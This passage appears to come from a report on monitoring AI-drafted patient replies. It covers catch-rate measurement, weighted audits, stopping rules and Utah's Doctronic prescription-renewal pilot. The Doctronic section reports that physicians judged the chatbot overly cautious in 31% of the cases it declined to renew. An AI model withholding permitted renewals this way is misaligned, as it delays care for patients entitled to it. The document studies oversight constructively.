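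### Measuring the catch rate

To measure d, the clinic needs a set of drafts it knows are harmful and a record of what the nurses did with them. It can plant the errors or look for real ones.

To plant an error, someone alters a good draft and puts it in the nurse's normal queue. Software must stop the altered draft from going out, whatever she decides, and then give her the original. The clinic should tell the nurses that this will happen but not when. If it adds one altered draft to the 50 type C drafts each day, the share of harmful drafts rises from 2% to about 4%, which is close enough to normal to limit the prevalence effect. After ten weeks, the clinic would have 50 results. If the nurses had caught 30, their estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 74%.

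Planted errors may be too easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers and asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters judged that 34% didn't fit with the surrounding sentences. The clinic can partly avoid this problem by reusing errors that the assistant made in the pilot test, and by planting omissions as well as false statements.

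The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of errors in the test. With Beck's rates of 82% for changed digits and 31% for broken rules, a test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of about 57%. If nine out of ten real errors were broken rules, the true rate would be about 36%. The clinic should measure each kind separately and weight the results by how often each occurs.

A measure of d should also weight errors by severity, because p* uses d to calculate how much harm a review prevents. In the clinic's invented estimate, the mildest 90% of harmful type C replies cause only 4.5% of the loss, so a nurse who caught all of those and no others would have a catch rate of 90% but prevent very little harm.

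To measure the catch rate for real errors, the clinic needs auditors who check the original drafts against the patients' records without knowing what the nurses decided. The audit has to include drafts the nurses approved, because those contain the errors they missed. Over 20 days, the assistant would write 1,000 type C drafts, about 20 of them harmful. If nurses had stopped 12 of those 20, the catch rate would again be 60%, but with an interval from about 36% to 81%. Auditing all 1,000 drafts at $20 each would cost $20,000.

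Auditors miss errors too. When two of Zhou's researchers marked up the same 33 notes, 171 errors were marked by both and another 158 by only one. The clinic can use such disagreement to estimate how many harmful drafts both of its auditors missed. Suppose one finds 15 harmful drafts, the other finds 16, and 12 are on both lists. The second auditor found 12 of the first one's 15, so she seems to find 80% of harmful drafts. If her 16 are 80% of the total, there are 20 harmful drafts, one more than the 19 the two found together. This estimate assumes that the drafts one auditor misses don't depend on which ones the other misses. If both tend to overlook omissions, the true total is higher and the nurses' catch rate is lower than it looks.

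Agreement between reviewers can't replace this work. Beck and colleagues point out that people who have all seen the same AI suggestion may agree because it influenced them all. Before they open the draft, the auditors should decide what a reply needs to contain.

The two methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Planted errors give quick results for failures that are too rare to wait for, such as a missing warning about a swollen face. The audit covers errors that nobody thought to plant. If nurses catch 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, the planted ones are probably too easy to spot, and the clinic should use the lower figure in its calculations.

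## Checking and changing the review points after launch

Some weeks after launch, a nurse at the invented clinic reads the type B drafts (explanations of test results) that the classifier flags, about 13 a day. The other 237 go out unread. The clinic learns from her corrections what was wrong with the flagged drafts but learns nothing about the unread ones, which a new drug, a flu season or an update to the model could have made worse since the pilot test.

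### Errors in replies that nobody reviewed

An organisation learns whether an output was right only if someone checks it, and its own rules determine which outputs people check. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the classifier stops detecting some kind of harmful draft, those drafts go out unread and the nurse finds fewer errors, so the assistant seems to have improved.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the replies that went out, whatever their scores. Every reply needs some chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. The clinic can sample more heavily where it expects trouble, as long as it records each reply's chance of selection and divides by that chance when it adds up the results. These are invented results for 40 days:

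| Classifier score | Replies sent unread | Chance of audit | Audited | Harmful | Estimated total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 200 | 4 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Below 0.3 | 8,462 | 1 in 40 | 212 | 1 | 1 × 40 = 40 |
| Both | 9,462 | | 412 | 5 | 60 |

The estimate is 60 harmful replies in 9,462, or 0.63%. Dividing 5 by 412 would give 1.2%, which is too high because the auditors read a far larger share of the riskier replies than of the others. In the clinic's test before launch, only ten drafts in these two groups were harmful.

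The audit also suggests that about 2% of replies scoring 0.3 to 0.5 are harmful, which is above p*, the 1.67% rate at which review becomes worthwhile for type B. But the audit found only four errors in that group, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The clinic should audit more of these replies before asking nurses to read them all. The single error found below 0.3 is even weaker evidence. It scales up to an estimated 40 harmful replies, but the true number could be anywhere from one to more than 200.

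At $20 each, the 412 audits cost about $8,200. Auditing at this rate all year would cost $51,500, more than the $46,500 the classifier saves. The clinic could run an audit of this size twice a year and check a smaller sample in between.

### When review can stop

A cautious clinic might launch with a nurse reading every type B draft and end that review once it had good evidence that it was unnecessary. Lijo uses the rule of three to estimate that about 3/p* audits in a row without a harmful draft would show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below the break-even point, p*. In Lijo's example, p* is 0.85% and the exact number of audits is 352.

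| Type | p* | Clean audits needed | Time to collect the drafts | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.67% | 180 | Under a day | $3,600 |
| C | 0.033% | 9,000 | 180 working days | $180,000 |

The auditors have to judge the drafts before a nurse changes them. For type C, the clinic could run the assistant in shadow mode, in which auditors assess its drafts but patients receive replies that clinicians wrote. Dropping the $4 review of type C drafts would save $50,000 a year, so the audit would take more than three and a half years to pay for itself. On these figures, the clinic will probably never have a good reason to stop reviewing advice about medication.

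The clinic could collect 180 type B drafts on the first day, but they would all come from one day's patients and one batch of laboratory reports. It should spread the sample over several weeks.

The rule is also hard to pass. If 0.5% of type B drafts are harmful, as the clinic estimates, they are good enough to release, but 180 in a row would be harmless only 41% of the time. A larger test that allows a few harmful drafts would be fairer. The clinic could decide in advance to audit 550 drafts and stop routine review if four or fewer are harmful. Drafts with a harm rate of p* would still pass less than 5% of the time, but those with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 86% of the time. The test would cost $11,000, compared with $250,000 a year for reviewing every type B draft.

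Both versions assume that auditors notice every harmful draft. If they notice only 80%, the clinic needs 225 clean audits instead of 180. If the reviewing nurse stops 30% of harmful drafts instead of 60%, p* doubles and the clinic needs 90 clean audits instead of 180, because it loses less by dropping a poor review. That is a reason to improve the review before deciding whether to drop it.

### Restarting the count

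The count applies to one version of the assistant answering one group of patients. A new model, a reworded prompt, a different source of documents or a new group of users can change the harm rate, so the old audits no longer apply after any of these changes. As *Large language models require a new form of oversight* points out, a hospital may not know when a supplier has updated the model. The clinic can run the same test messages every week to look for unannounced changes. For type C, one update during the 180 days would reset the count to zero.

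An automatic test can reject a bad new version before anyone spends money on audits. Each time developers merge a change to Maiorano's marketing assistant, software runs a set of test conversations and measures task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and use of sources. It promotes the new version if all five measures meet their thresholds, rejects it if any falls below 70% of its threshold, and otherwise holds it for an engineer. In 38 runs, the software rejected two versions. Both would have passed if it hadn't measured how often answers cited a source when they needed one.

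The clinic would need a stricter rule for safety, because under Maiorano's 95% threshold, a version that passed only 67% of the safety tests would go to an engineer instead of being rejected outright. Even passing every test shows only that a version handles the test messages, so the audits still have to start again.

If the clinic starts a new count after each harmful draft, it will eventually get 180 clean drafts in a row, however bad the assistant is. If the harm rate were exactly p*, this would take about 1,180 drafts on average, or five days' worth.

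The clinic should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and make each one harder to pass. If it allows five, each on fresh drafts, it can limit the chance of wrongly passing to 1% per attempt instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any of them at no more than 5%. A clean test then takes 4.6/p* drafts, or 276 for type B.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

Organisations often reduce review in stages. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions under a temporary waiver of state rules. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

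The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
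| 3 | All later ones | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The first 250 patients were to cover all of the roughly 190 medicines on the list together, or little more than one patient for each. The Utah Office of AI Policy later changed the rule. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now reaches phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves. Fortune (2026) had already reported a count per category when the pilot launched in January. The office also took two drugs off the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

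Counting by group is a clear improvement, but 250 reviews without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. A group may also contain drugs with very different dangers. The original list puts low-dose aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger anti-clotting drug.

About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published at that point, described the results of the first five months. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the chatbot didn't recommend renewal, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and called it overly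 cautious in the other 31%.

The 91% is the more useful figure, because asking a second physician could only raise it. All the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the chatbot as often as with each other, which is encouraging, though automation bias may account for some of the agreement. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months the state had heard of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits.

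Doctronic's agreement lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. For a second company, Legion Health, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fail that test if the two companies count disagreements the same way. A fixed minimum is better because it prevents anyone from deciding after seeing the results that they were good enough.

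On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. Officials argued that the pilot was safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In July, Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

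The officials' answer covers only phase 1. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the plan for after that, when physicians check renewals only occasionally. Suppose the chatbot approved 1,000 renewals a month and five were harmful. Physicians who reviewed 10% of them would find one harmful renewal every two months on average, probably too late to help that patient. Whether Utah can accept that depends on how often the chatbot makes errors and how serious they are, and Utah has to establish both during phase 1.

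### What to record

Doctronic must log every decision the chatbot makes and report monthly on renewals, complaints and any harm it learns of. It must also report agreement with physicians separately for approvals and refusals. This is sensible because the combined rate, about 85% based on the published figures, would not show that most of the disagreement on refusals was about too much caution.

The clinic needs a record for each draft that lets it reconstruct what happened and estimate error rates later:

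- the patient's message, the draft and the reply that went out
- the versions of the model, prompt, rules and documents
- the output type, the scores and the thresholds in force that day
- the chance that the reply had of being audited
- who reviewed it, what they decided and why
- any complaint or harm that followed

People tend to forget to record the chance each output had of being selected for audit. Without that figure, the clinic can't weight old results properly once it has changed its sampling rates a few times. The clinic should also limit who can open these records, since they contain health information.

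### Signals that should tighten review at once

If patients are being hurt, the review points should change without waiting for an audit. In Utah's newer pilots, which let AI systems begin a treatment, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. One of these companies, Nolla Health, prescribes acne creams. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians approve prescriptions for its first 100 patients in advance and review those for the next 500 afterwards.

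The clinic writes its own triggers, with invented figures:

| Signal | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incident | One reply that caused, or could easily have caused, death or lasting injury | Hold all replies of that type and look for similar ones already sent |
| Complaints | Six about type B in a week, when two are normal | Review all type B drafts and audit the past week's replies |
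| Scores | 25 or more type B flags in a day, or three or fewer, when 13 are normal | Audit 50 unflagged drafts before sending more |
| Queue | More drafts waiting than nurses can read that day | Hold the drafts and call in another nurse |

Too few flags can be as bad a sign as too many, because the classifier may be missing harmful drafts. With these figures, chance alone would set off the complaints trigger about once a year, and the scores trigger slightly less often. The clinic can accept these false alarms because reviewing every type B draft for a day costs about $950 more than usual, if enough nurses are available. Releasing those drafts unread would cost $10,000 a day if a fault made 10% of them harmful.

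For the same reason, any nurse on duty should be able to tighten review without asking permission. Loosening it should require a planned audit and the agreement of several people, including a doctor and the person who handles complaints. The manager whose budget pays for the nurses shouldn't make that decision alone. Utah similarly lets its companies propose safety benchmarks but not set them, and a company that misses one doesn't advance.

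*Large language models require a new form of oversight* recommends naming in advance the person who will find the cause of a fault. It also recommends that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI, because an organisation can't easily switch a system off if nobody remembers how to do the work.

### Using reviewers' corrections

A nurse's correction can help improve the system as well as the one reply. Developers can turn repeated corrections into rules, as in Jerry and colleagues' system for medication instructions, and use errors that require judgement as training examples for the classifier. Both kinds should also go into the bank of test messages. Maiorano's team added real failures to its bank, which grew from 59 scenarios to 133. The assistant's success rate fell somewhat as the tests became harder, so a team that expands its bank should also keep an unchanged set of tests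 for comparing versions.

Selective labels can bias the retrained classifier. If the clinic trains it only on drafts that nurses reviewed, the new version will learn mostly from drafts the old one flagged. The training set should also include the randomly audited replies, weighted as before. The clinic should keep some of the corrected drafts out of training to test the new classifier on errors it hasn't seen.

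Corrections that loosen a check need more care than those that tighten one. A rule that only holds back more drafts can't release anything the old rules would have stopped, so the clinic can add it immediately. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could loosen its system to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many of its escalations too cautious. Those escalations were about 9% of all cases. The 91% agreement rate doesn't cover them, because it describes only renewals the chatbot recommended. After such a change, physicians should review the newly approved kinds of case from the beginning.

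Most changes restart the count, so a clinic that adjusts its prompt every few days will never finish a count. It could fix dangerous faults immediately and save the other changes for one release every few months.

### Monitoring by task or by capability

The clinic has so far monitored each output type separately. In 2025, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposed grouping tasks by the capability they share, such as summarising or translating. Hospitals monitor older medical models one task at a time because developers trained each model for one task on one population, and its performance will probably decline as that population changes. A language model uses the same capabilities in many tasks, so one weakness can cause errors in all of them.

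The proposal describes an imaginary hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from consultations and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves something out in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports of these omissions, it finds that they occur when the input is too long, and it adds a step to shorten the input for all three tasks.

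Pooling audit results across different kinds of document helps because errors are rare. Suppose the clinic also used its assistant for referral letters and consultation summaries, and normally found a serious omission in 0.5% of documents. It audits 150 documents of each of the three kinds and finds two omissions in each set. At the normal rate, a set of 150 would contain two or more omissions about 17% of the time, so no single set would cause concern. All 450 documents together would contain six or more less than 3% of the time, so the combined result is worth investigating.

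But the clinic can't set its review points this way, because a pooled error rate counts an omitted parking instruction the same as an omitted warning about a swollen face. According to the proposal, very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. The proposal also reports no trial of the method in a working hospital.

The two methods can share one set of audits. The clinic can label each error with the output type and the capability that failed, such as reading the record or summarising. It would use the totals by capability to look for common causes, and the totals by output type to decide which outputs a nurse must read.
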